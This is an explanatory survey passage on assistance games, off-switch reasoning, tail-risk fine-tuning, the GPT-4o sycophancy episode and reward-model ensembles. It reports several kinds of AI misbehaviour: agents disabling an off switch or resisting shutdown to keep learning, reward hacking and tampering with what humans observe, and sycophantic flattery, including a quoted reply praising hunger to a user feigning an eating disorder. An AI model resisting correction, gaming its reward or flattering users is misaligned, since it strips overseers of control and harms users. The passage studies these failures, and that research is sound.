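Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has argued that an assistance-game agent would resist shutdown even while it was still unsure what people want, a problem he calls fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an AI that thinks people are equally likely to want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The AI starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer reaches for the off switch.

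The AI can now rule out blue paperclips. It could guess between red paperclips and yellow staples, or make some of each. It could also let the programmer switch it off, on the grounds that people left to themselves will pursue what they really want. The off-switch game leads us to expect this choice. But the AI could instead resist the shutdown, find out which product people prefer, and then make that.

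This can also happen in the numerical example. If the human makes mistakes 5% of the time, waiting is worth 8 − 12 × 0.05 = 7.4. A robot that could disable the switch, learn the sign of U by watching her, and then decide would get the full 8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that other sources of information could give the robot a motive to disable the switch.

If the true reward is among the robot's hypotheses, the human loses little, since the robot ends up doing what she wants. If the true reward is not among them, the robot eventually expects to learn nothing more, and from then on it acts on the mean of its remaining hypotheses. A robot that foresees this has a reason to protect itself from the start.

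*Astral Codex Ten* put the argument to Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of *The Off-Switch Game*, and published the exchange. Russell replied that an AI with more to learn will act cautiously and ask permission, and that it could become certain of a terrible goal only if its prior had given every other goal a probability of zero. Yudkowsky answered that the AI will stop investigating once further evidence is no longer worth gathering, even if it is still uncertain. He expects the mean of its hypotheses at that point to be far from what people value.

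Russell also argued that the prior doesn't need to include the true reward. If it includes one that delivers 99.9% of the true reward's value, people would still do far better than by their own efforts. This is right if closeness is measured by results, but a reward function can agree with the true one almost everywhere and still lead to terrible results. The courier's proxy, for example, was correct for the bridge and the road and wrong only about the chemical plant.

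Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two disagree about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human wishes that nobody can correct. That depends on how complete a prior designers can write. Carey's games suggest that a small error is enough, although they include only errors that Carey introduced deliberately. Yudkowsky adds that even a flawless rule for learning human values would produce an AI that needs no correction rather than one that accepts it, and that a single mistake in the rule would leave people with an AI that needs correction but doesn't accept it.

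### When the robot knows things the human does not

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber and colleagues dropped this assumption. In their example, a person asks an assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant has a piece of code and can tell whether it is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

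| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person's best response is to allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only with modern code. This works because legacy code never does much harm, and the person can infer that the code is modern when the assistant asks. So the best assistant sometimes acts without asking, even though the person is perfectly rational and they share a goal.

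Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer if the human knows everything it knows. Short of that, giving the human more information does not reliably make the assistant defer more. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits if the person sees only the first digit of the version number, but if she sees the full number, the assistant's best plan is to run one type of code without asking. Letting the assistant send her a few short messages can also make it defer less.

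In these examples, bypassing the human benefits her because the payoffs are her true payoffs. Bypassing becomes dangerous when the payoff function leaves something out, because an assistant that knows much more than its user will often find it best to act alone, and it will then be acting on a faulty reward.

### From four payoffs to Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only for toy problems, with around ten possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant for a game based on Minecraft, in which players build things out of blocks. A human has a plan for a house, and the assistant has to help build it without seeing the plan. There are more than 10^400 possible plans. Each correct placement or removal of a block by either player earns one point, and each mistake loses one.

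Training the assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, failed. Most of the assistant's guesses early in training were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero adapts AlphaZero, which plays Go and chess by searching through possible moves, and separates guessing the plan from deciding what to do. AssistanceZero's neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next, and a search uses both predictions to choose an action.

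With a simulated human, the assistant built about 27% of the house and cut the human's building actions from 200 to 158. The best version of PPO built 7%. In a study with real players, people rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate one. The assistant also responded well to correction. When it had built a wall too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

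That is encouraging, but the experiment did not test the conditions that worried Carey and Yudkowsky. The test houses were new to the assistant but came from the same collection as the training houses, the scoring rule was exactly right, and the player could not switch the assistant off. Laidlaw and colleagues do raise one concern relevant to resistance. To help PPO, they also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, and they warn that this could be dangerous because such an assistant might gain by keeping the human from building.

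The method also needs a model of how people behave. The most effective model combined planning with imitation of five people recorded over 18 sessions. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest having one model play the user and another judge whether the assistant completed the task.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a system that needs no training and handles goals expressed in ordinary language, which earlier methods for solving assistance games cannot. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and gives each a weight. For each possible question, the system simulates the user's answers and estimates how much they would improve its actions. It asks only if the improvement outweighs the downside of asking, which is the same comparison the robot makes in the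 off-switch game.

On a benchmark of household tasks with hidden preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44%, and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. When users could correct an answer afterwards, REVOIR asked fewer questions and relied on the corrections. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions when given more computation for reasoning, apparently because they spent it improving their answer. Language models simulated the users in these tests.

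Overconfidence is a practical problem for any such system. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026), which studies how language models settle on what a user wants during a conversation, reports that larger models were better at ranking the right task highly. But on a set of command-line tasks, the share of cases in which the model was confident and wrong rose from 4.8% for the 9-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 to 17.9% for the 397-billion-parameter version. A model that is confident and wrong assigns little value to asking or waiting.

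Another approach avoids guessing the goal. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a coding assistant to write only the predictable parts of a program and leave the real choices to the programmer. The assistant does not need a prior over goals, so it cannot have a wrong one, but it also cannot take on tasks in which people want it to make the choices.

### The courier with an off switch

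Suppose the courier robot thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that driving through the chemical plant is worth −1,000 instead of 6.5. Its owner can switch it off before the trip, and she makes the wrong decision 1% of the time. The expected value is about 6.40 if the robot acts at once and about 6.43 if it waits for her decision, so it waits. If she switches it off, the probability that the trip is worth −1,000 rises to about 1%. The trip's expected value then falls to about −3.4, which gives the robot its own reason to stay away from the plant.

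This protects against a harm that the written reward leaves out, but only if the owner knows about the harm. If she has never heard of the residue, she lets the robot go, and the robot counts her silence as approval. After a single trip, the robot's estimate of the probability of harm drops to about one in a million. If the robot gave the harmful hypothesis zero probability at the start, no number of presses of the off switch will raise it.

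An agent has much less to gain from reward hacking in an assistance game. The courier that scans parcels as delivered without leaving the depot gains nothing, because a scan is only evidence that someone received a parcel. Laidlaw and colleagues make the same point about language models, which can earn high ratings by fooling the people who rate them. But training still requires a reward. In Minecraft, a computer could compare the house with the plan. In the proposal for language models, a second model judges the result, and an assistant might learn to exploit that judge's mistakes. Garber and colleagues cite work in which, even in an assistance game, an assistant does better by tampering with what the human can observe.

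The approach helps most with resistance to correction. Under a fixed reward, the courier robot that maximised CVaR at 5% chose the back street, which always earns 5 points, over the road, where the operator recalls it on 5% of days. Now suppose the robot believes that a delivery by either route would do 100 points of damage on exactly those days. The road still averages 5.7, but the back street averages 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 100 = −0.25. By CVaR at 5%, the road scores 0 and the back street −100. Both the risk-neutral and the tail-averse robot now take the road, where the operator can stop them. If the robots came to believe that the recalls were random, the tail-averse one would return to the back street.

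## Language models trained against their worst answers, and the GPT-4o flattery episode

The courier robot had only a few routes, so its designers could list every return. A language model can give far too many answers to list, and a user may receive a terrible one that no developer has seen. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that a chatbot may handle billions of queries, so even a failure that occurs once in a million answers matters. Several groups have therefore trained language models with tail-risk objectives. The returns in their experiments are scores from another model, so the result depends on which answers that model scores badly.

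### From ratings to a score

Developers often tune a language model by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which has three steps. They first train the model to imitate good answers. Then they have it write two answers to the same prompt and ask a person which is better. They use many such choices to fit a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single numerical score. The fit uses the same rule that turned TrashBot's preferences into a posterior, under which a person is more likely to choose an answer the further its score exceeds the other's. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

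In the final step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score for moving away from the original model. The score is a proxy reward because it reflects which of two answers people preferred, and that may not be the answer that serves them best.

### Learning from the worst answers in a batch

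Some developers cap the average harmfulness of a model's answers, but then many harmless answers can offset a few vile ones. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2024) uses CVaR instead. In each round of training, the model completes 128 prompts and learns only from the completions with the lowest returns, whereas ordinary training would use all 128.

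A model that trained only on failures would have few good completions to learn from. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore start with a model that has already learned from positive text. They use the full batch for the first 30 rounds, then shrink it steadily, keeping only the worst completions. When the model is continuing film reviews, the batch reaches the worst 40%, or 52 completions, after about 185 of the 194 rounds. For comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, it shrinks to the worst 20%.

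They tested the method on GPT-2, a small early language model. It had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and Wikipedia comments and web text without toxicity. Existing sentiment and toxicity classifiers scored the text, so these tests did not involve a reward model fitted to human choices. The table gives the average score, where higher is better, on the most negative or toxic openings. The ranges are standard deviations over three training runs.

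| Training | Film reviews | Wikipedia comments | Web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.61 | 0.35 | 1.66 |
| Imitation of positive text | −2.47 | 0.53 | 1.15 |
| Reinforcement learning on the average | −1.16 ± 0.37 | 1.69 ± 0.03 | 2.56 ± 0.08 |
| Reinforcement learning on CVaR | −0.44 ± 0.51 | 2.06 ± 0.06 | 2.83 ± 0.05 |

Training on CVaR gave the best scores on all three tasks. The lead is clear for toxicity but less certain for film reviews, where scores varied widely between runs.

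CVaR training also raised the average over all openings, which is more surprising because ordinary training optimizes that average directly. In single runs, the average rose from 4.29 with ordinary training to 4.58 on web text, and from 1.01 to 1.24 on film reviews with the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. Difficult openings may leave the most room for improvement. The CVaR-trained models may also have moved further from the original model and incurred a larger penalty for it, which would fit the fact that they were slightly worse at predicting ordinary review text.

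The scores don't show whether a completion fits the review it continues. One sample review calls a film awful and its plot stupid, and breaks off at the words "The acting". The CVaR-trained model continues "was fantastic and I loved", and its completion scores +0.69. The ordinarily trained model describes something mean and creepy before concluding that "it's still a good movie", and scores −1.50. The CVaR-trained model did better at the task, which was to sound positive, but a reviewer who thought the plot was stupid would not go on like that. The classifier measures how positive the text sounds, and negative reviews fill the low tail, so CVaR training concentrates on replacing negative opinions with praise.

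The toxicity scores also don't measure whether a text makes sense or is true. After the opening "Crap Article", the CVaR-trained model wrote a civil text that made little sense, and it scored +1.36. A polite falsehood could score just as well, so a smaller tail of low scores would not protect anyone from it.

### One model for every tail size

With this method, developers have to fix the tail size before training. A medical advice service may need a smaller tail than a fiction-writing service, and would then need its own model. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a single model that takes the tail size as an input. A small network converts the tail size into a mixture of five sets of adjustments to the model, which together add about 1% to its size. Another network predicts the threshold b in the CVaR formula for each prompt and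 tail size, and training improves the threshold and the answers together.

Liu and colleagues also define the tail differently. Chaudhary and colleagues pool completions of different prompts, so the hard prompts tend to fill the tail. Liu and colleagues generate several answers to each prompt and look at the worst of those. This would matter with a reward model fitted to human choices, because people compare answers to the same prompt, and adding 5 points to every answer to one prompt would fit their choices equally well. Such a constant could move all the answers to that prompt into or out of a pooled tail, much as constants upset the worst-case planning in Lavaland. The constant has no effect when each prompt has its own tail.

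They trained the model on tails of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% and tested it on sizes in between. For comparison, they used the earlier method to train separate models with fixed tails. The main tests used Pythia-70M, which has only 70 million parameters. The table shows the probability that a classifier assigned to a text being toxic or positive, averaged over the worst 20% or the worst 80% of answers:

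| Tail used in training | Toxic, worst 20% | Toxic, worst 80% | Positive, worst 20% | Positive, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, fixed | 29.2% | 9.4% | 29% | 89% |
| 10%, fixed | 10.5% | 8.6% | 66% | 79% |
| Adjustable | 10.5% | 8.3% | 67% | 90% |

Training on the worst 90% of answers is close to ordinary training. The resulting model scored almost as well as the others on a broad average of toxicity, but its worst answers were far more toxic. Training on the worst 10% largely removed that difference. On film reviews, the same training made the worst answers more positive but lowered the broader average, although those results varied by 20 points or more between runs. The adjustable model did well at both tail sizes. Describing the desired level of caution in the prompt worked poorly.

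To check that the gains were not specific to the scorers, Liu and colleagues had another language model, Google's Gemma 4, rate the answers for safety. On prompts from a dataset of harmful requests, Gemma rated the adjustable model above the untuned one every time, and only slightly below models trained separately for each tail size. This makes the improvement in safety more credible. But Gemma, like the scorers, was used to detect unsafe answers, so its ratings provide little evidence about other kinds of faults. Liu and colleagues warn that training against an imperfect scorer may lead to reward hacking or superficial improvements.

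### Risk as drift from the original model

*Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses the concern that tuning may pull a language model away from the original and damage its reasoning, which has little to do with harmful answers. The method builds on direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the language model without a reward model, making preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. It measures drift at each token (a word or part of a word) and applies CVaR or entropic risk at every step. This makes it strict in the same way as an adversary who gets a fresh budget each time the courier crosses the bridge.

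On film reviews and a set of 170,000 dialogues, the resulting models generally drifted less than those from a risk-neutral method that also works token by token. They were usually at least as accurate at ranking preferred answers above rejected ones. On AlpacaEval, an instruction-following test, the better of two versions won 55.7% of comparisons after a correction for answer length. The best risk-neutral method won 53.0%, and ordinary direct preference optimisation won 44.7%.

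Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not be fully effective against toxic content. Keeping a model close to the original preserves its abilities but can also preserve its faults.

### Answers too rare to turn up

Even with a perfect scorer, a model trained with CVaR can only learn from bad answers that appear during training. Chaudhary and colleagues' film-review model wrote 24,832 completions in its 194 rounds of training, so a failure with a one-in-a-million chance per completion would have had about a 2.5% chance of appearing at all. As training succeeds, bad answers become rarer and training stops correcting them.

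Zhao and colleagues therefore train another language model to look for bad answers. It aims to produce each answer y with a probability proportional to

p(y) · e^(−βr(y))

where p(y) is the probability that the main model gives the answer, r(y) is its score, and β sets how strongly the search favours low scores. Training lowers the main model's probability of the answers this search finds, while ordinary reinforcement learning keeps up the average score.

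In a small test, the researchers had a model add two tokens to the words "This man is a" and calculated the exact probability that it would use a word from a list made up mostly of swear words. Ordinary reinforcement learning quickly reduced this probability, then made little further progress. The new method kept reducing it to a much lower level, with nearly the same average score, but the method takes about twice as much computation per update.

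Tail-risk training can therefore reduce failures that the score penalises, although most of the tests so far involved small models. Searching for low-scoring answers extends this to rarer failures. But the formula gives higher-scoring answers less weight, so the search tends to miss harmful answers that score well.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used every week. The update made the model much more inclined to flatter users and agree with them, a tendency researchers call *sycophancy*. According to OpenAI, the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger. Its replies included "I celebrate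 the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew."

OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025) attributes the "overly supportive but disingenuous" answers to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training in more detail. OpenAI combines many reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

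OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, the offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good, and the small number of users who were given the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation that measured sycophancy. It chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

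By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### Where flattery would have fallen

A tail-risk objective using the same score would probably not have prevented this, because flattering answers seem to have scored well. This is an inference, since OpenAI does not describe a version of the update trained to avoid its worst scores. Reinforcement learning makes higher-scoring answers more likely, so when flattery becomes more common during such training, the simplest explanation is that it scored higher than the alternatives. The favourable user tests also support this explanation, though the changes to memory and data may have contributed as well.

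Stanford researchers ran a later experiment with 2,405 people, which Lee (2026) summarises in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*. People who talked with a flattering AI became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise, but they also trusted that AI more and were keener to use it again. A thumbs-up records the user's satisfaction with the answer but not its effect on other people, such as a friend who never gets an apology.

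Aversion to risk could even have made things worse. Suppose that a user asks about a business plan with a serious flaw, and that the scores are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Answer | Score | Mean | CVaR at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the flaw | 8 (90%), or −5 if the user takes offence (10%) | 6.7 | −5 |
| Praises the plan | 6 | 6 | 6 |

In this example, training on the average favours the honest answer, but training on CVaR favours praise because praise never offends anyone. In the real GPT-4o update, flattery apparently scored well on average too, so both kinds of training would have encouraged it.

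Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who evaluate them to look better without improving. This is reward hacking. Sycophancy also harms users in ways that a thumbs-up cannot record, so the reward leaves out that harm. A tail-risk objective can reduce either failure only if the harmful answers also happen to score badly.

Some of the worst answers, such as those praising users for starving themselves, may have been in the low-scoring tail even while everyday flattery scored well. That would have happened if the primary reward signal penalised such praise heavily enough. OpenAI has not published scores that would show whether it did.

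### Repairing the score

After the episode, OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and would test for sycophancy before releasing a model. If the score had penalised flattery from the start, flattering answers would have been in the tail, and training on CVaR would have made them rarer. But training on the average would also have discouraged flattery, so most of the protection would have come from the better score. CVaR would have helped mainly with flattery too rare to affect the average much.

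Training on the tail may also require a larger correction than training on the average. In the business-plan example, training on the average favours honesty without any correction. Training on CVaR at 10% favours honesty only if the score deducts more than 11 points for praising a flawed plan, because the honest answer still scores −5 when the user takes offence.

OpenAI's primary signal had been working against flattery until the other signals outweighed it. Developers could keep several scores separate and take the worst one, as some methods with multiple reward models do, but this would only help against flattery if at least one score penalised it. In April 2025 the warning came from testers' impressions and users' complaints, which were evidence about the true reward that didn't come from the score.

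### Flattery in later models

Later models still flatter. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chat products of September 2026. Every model gave people more arguments for what they were already inclined to do than against it, and there was no trend over time. Губайловский (2026), in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, reports that Stanford researchers tested 20 models from mid-2024 to late 2026 for 50 known quirks of language models. Nearly half of the quirks had practically disappeared, but the tendency to agree with users had grown stronger. The studies used different tests, so both results may be right, and neither suggests that newer models flatter less.

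Evidence also suggests that tuning produces some of this behaviour. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, examined 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. The habit of dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent before tuning and present in every tuned version. When the objection named an alternative answer, most tuned models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Tuning includes imitation of good answers as well as training on preferences, so these results do not show that the reward alone is responsible.

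In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in conversations where a simulated user sends five messages and may repeat a request or push back. Under sustained pressure, the models tended to give in to the user. When told to put accuracy first, they became cold and dismissive instead. The researchers chose scenarios likely to cause failures, so the test does not measure how often models give in during everyday use.

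This loss of warmth shows why it is hard to write a score that penalises flattery. In one example from Pulipaka and colleagues, a user who believes that the earth is flat has just been humiliated for it. A good answer says that the earth is round and is kind about the humiliation. The researchers score accuracy and support separately because, they argue, many existing tests penalise any acknowledgement of a user's feelings. If a developer's score treated all sympathy as flattery, the kind answer would fall in the low tail, and CVaR training would focus on removing the kindness.

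## Reward-model ensembles: disagreement as a warning

Training on CVaR steers a language model away from low scores but treats every score as correct. A developer who doubts the scores can train several reward models, called an *ensemble*, and compare their ratings. If one model rates an answer far above the others, at least one of them must be wrong, and the developer can hold back the reward. The models serve roughly the same purpose as TrashBot's reward hypotheses, so an ensemble adds some uncertainty about the goal to training that otherwise has none.

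### Combining the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining the scores R₁, …, R_k that k reward models give to the same answer:

Plain mean = (R₁ + … + R_k) / k

Worst case = the lowest of R₁, …, R_k

Penalised mean = the plain mean − λ · (the variance of R₁, …, R_k)

The number λ sets how much disagreement counts against an answer. The language model then trains on the combined score as it would on any other.

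Suppose a user asks how to fix a dripping tap, and three reward models score a correct answer and two bad ones. The numbers are invented, and λ is 0.5.

| Answer | Model A | Model B | Model C | Plain mean | Worst case | Penalised mean | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.7 | 5 |
| Off-topic | 12 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Padded list that never mentions the washer | 8 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7.7 | 1 |

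Model A scores the off-topic answer far too high, which puts it ahead of the correct answer on the plain mean. The other two rules rank the correct answer above it. But the padded list ranks first under all three rules. The three models' scores for it vary no more than their scores for the correct answer, so the scores give no warning.

Hahami and colleagues showed that all three rules come from entropic risk, applied across the members. In the formula (1/β) · ln E[exp(βR)], a β close to zero gives the plain mean and a very negative β gives the worst case. The penalised mean approximates this formula using only the mean and variance. It can penalise too heavily. Here it gives the off-topic answer −3, although no member scored it below 3. The exact formula with the matching β of −1 gives that answer 3.4, which still ranks it below the correct answer.

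These comparisons only make sense if the models use the same scale. Preferences between two answers to one prompt don't determine what constant is added to both scores, just as the designer's behaviour left a constant undetermined in Lavaland. If models B and C scored every answer to this question 10 points higher, the lowest score would always come from model A, and the worst-case rule would choose the off-topic answer. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevented this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the scores of each compared pair towards zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring uncertainty in reward models, notes that developers often overlook this step.

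### Over-optimisation when a computer defines the true reward

When a language model trains against a fixed reward model, its proxy reward usually keeps rising, but its true reward often rises for a while and then falls. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*. Measuring the fall requires a true reward, and human ratings are expensive, so Coste and colleagues used a design by Leo Gao and others in which a large "gold" reward model replaces human raters.

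The researchers used a gold model with 7 billion parameters to choose between paired answers, then trained proxy reward models of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters on those choices. In some runs they flipped 25% of the choices, because human raters disagree about that often. Each ensemble had five members trained on the same data, differing only in their random seed, which set the starting values of the final layer and the order of the examples.

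The first experiments used best-of-n sampling, where a language model writes n answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score. The largest n was 12,500. With the 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% over a single model, and by about 75% when a quarter of the choices in the data were wrong. Over-optimisation did not appear with the worst case or the penalised mean, but it did appear with the plain mean when the data contained wrong choices.

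The ensembles worked less well under reinforcement learning. The two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced performance.

In 2023 this was a strong result for a method that takes little compute. But the gold model was right by definition, so the test could not include a mistake that most human raters make. The wrong choices were random, so they did not consistently favour any kind of answer.

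### Separate pretraining and shared hacks

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for two of their three tasks and reached a more mixed conclusion. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five models of each size differed only in the random seed, which determined their starting parameters and the sample of text they read. The researchers then turned each model into a reward model five times, with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size for each task: summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that fit the source.

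On familiar data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point or less. But when choosing the best of 16 new answers, two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time, on both the Reddit and the assistant task. When one model picked an answer, models that shared its pretraining also tended to overrate it, while separately pretrained models scored it clearly lower. The preference data evidently leave much undetermined about how to score new answers, and pretraining influences the scores a reward model gives them.

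Separate pretraining therefore makes a better ensemble. In best-of-n sampling on Reddit posts with the largest reward models, a still larger one compared the chosen summaries with those of the original language model:

| Scores from | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| A single reward model | 85.3% |
| Five models with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five models with separate pretraining | 90% |

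Both ensembles in the table used the plain mean, which was usually as good as any other rule. The worst-case rule was generally inferior.

Even in the separately pretrained ensembles, Eisenstein and colleagues found five habits that every member rewarded and that reinforcement learning strengthened. The assistant began formatting about half of its answers as lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains fewer claims that a fact-checker could reject.

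Some of this comes from the preference data. Raters had slightly favoured longer Reddit summaries, and training exaggerated that preference. But they had not favoured lists, since about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that ensembles measure uncertainty well near cases that are hard to judge, but that training pushes answers far from those cases, into regions where all members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

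The judge in the table was trained on the same preferences as the ensembles. A separate language model that had no access to those preferences found more reward hacking.

### What an extra member is worth

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out how shared errors limit an ensemble. Let J members each have errors with variance σ², and let ρ be the average correlation between the errors of two members. The error of the mean score then has the variance

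σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J)

which is what J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent members would achieve. If ρ is 0.5, five members are worth 1.7 independent ones, and a million members are worth just under two. In tests with real reward models, Afrin and Shihab found that four were worth about 1.5.

Language models used as judges have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a nine-judge panel is worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas we would expect less than one such item if their errors were independent. In half of these cases, the judges reported a contradiction that was not there.

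Adding reward models to an ensemble removes their separate errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a growing ensemble leads to the behaviour that is best under the models' average reward, which still includes any bias they share.

Afrin and Shihab also proved that nobody can detect a shared error from the scores alone. The padded list received 8, 9 and 7. Those scores fit a true reward of 1 with a shared error of 7 just as well as a true reward of 8 with no shared error, so any statistic computed from them is the same in both cases. The same problem arises when a hypothesis is missing from the posterior.

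Distinguishing the two cases requires evidence from outside the ensemble, and that evidence has flaws too. If the developer checks the ensemble against one better judge, they cannot tell that judge's random errors from an error that all the members share. Two outside judges with unrelated errors, such as an exact answer key and a separate reward model, can solve this problem. Afrin and Shihab tried to derive a guarantee this way for school mathematics problems, but the bound they got from 80 prompts was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a tight bound would require about 100,000 pairs of answers.

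Shared errors come from at least two sources, the base model and the raters. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found systematic differences in values between reward models built on Meta's Llama and on Google's Gemma, even when the preference data were the same. A developer can reduce the first kind of error by mixing base models. But if the raters tend to prefer a confident answer to a correct one, every model that fits their choices well will learn the same preference, whatever its pretraining.

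### Does disagreement predict error?

Even when members disagree, the disagreement may reveal little about quality. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained two reward models with different seeds on the choices of a larger model that stood in for the true reward. On ordinary answers, the gap between the two models' scores was almost uncorrelated with true quality (−0.05). On unfamiliar answers with very large gaps, the correlation was −0.70, so a larger gap usually meant a worse answer. This stronger correlation is partly due to the selection method, which favoured answers that one of the two models scored low. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that large disagreements are a useful warning, but that penalising small ones may mostly add noise to training. They acknowledge that their method can miss bad answers that all the models rate highly.

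*Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) found a similar limit in another field, using ensembles of world models, which predict how a physical scene will change. When the models predicted the next moment of a familiar scene, their disagreement ranked the errors fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.56. The ranking got worse for predictions further ahead. Over whole sequences, disagreement predicted error no better than a count of the steps since the start, because disagreement and error both grow with time.

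*RewardUQ* compared two kinds of ensemble with two other ways of measuring a reward model's uncertainty, and none of the four was consistently best. The choice of starting model mattered more than the method, and starting from a model already tuned to score answers helped most. Larger models brought diminishing returns, apparently because they were more overconfident. These tests used fixed sets of comparisons, without any reinforcement learning. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a reward model has to be reliable for the answers that optimisation will produce, and accuracy on existing ratings does not establish that.

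Much of an ensemble's benefit may not depend on disagreement. Afrin and Shihab used five reward models to choose among 32 attempted solutions to each mathematics problem. Success rates were low throughout because a weak language model wrote the solutions. Using five reward models instead of one raised the success rate by 2.8 percentage points. Choosing by the mean score picked a correct solution for 10.0% of the problems. Choosing by the worst-case score and penalizing disagreement each did so for 10.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. These methods added little because averaging had already cancelled most of the errors that disagreement could have exposed.

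### Too little data, divided opinion and noise

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten identical reward models on the same preferences and had them score a short answer about who created Superman. The scores varied widely. A single measure of spread can mix three things that call for different responses:

| Source of spread | Example | Effect of more ratings | Sensible response |
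|---|---|---|---|
| Too little data | Raters have hardly ever compared answers about Faroese inheritance law | The spread shrinks | Avoid such answers, or collect ratings |
| People who disagree | Half the raters like blunt advice and half hate it | The division remains | Find out what this user wants |
| Noise | A rater clicks the wrong button, or the random seed changes the training | The errors average out | Average more ratings or more models |

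If a developer penalises all spread in the reward models' scores, whatever its cause, the language model learns to avoid contested subjects as well as unfamiliar ones. Ordinary ensembles can also fail to detect divided opinion. When thousands of raters split evenly between two answers, every reward model learns to score the two equally, so the models agree with each other even though the raters don't.

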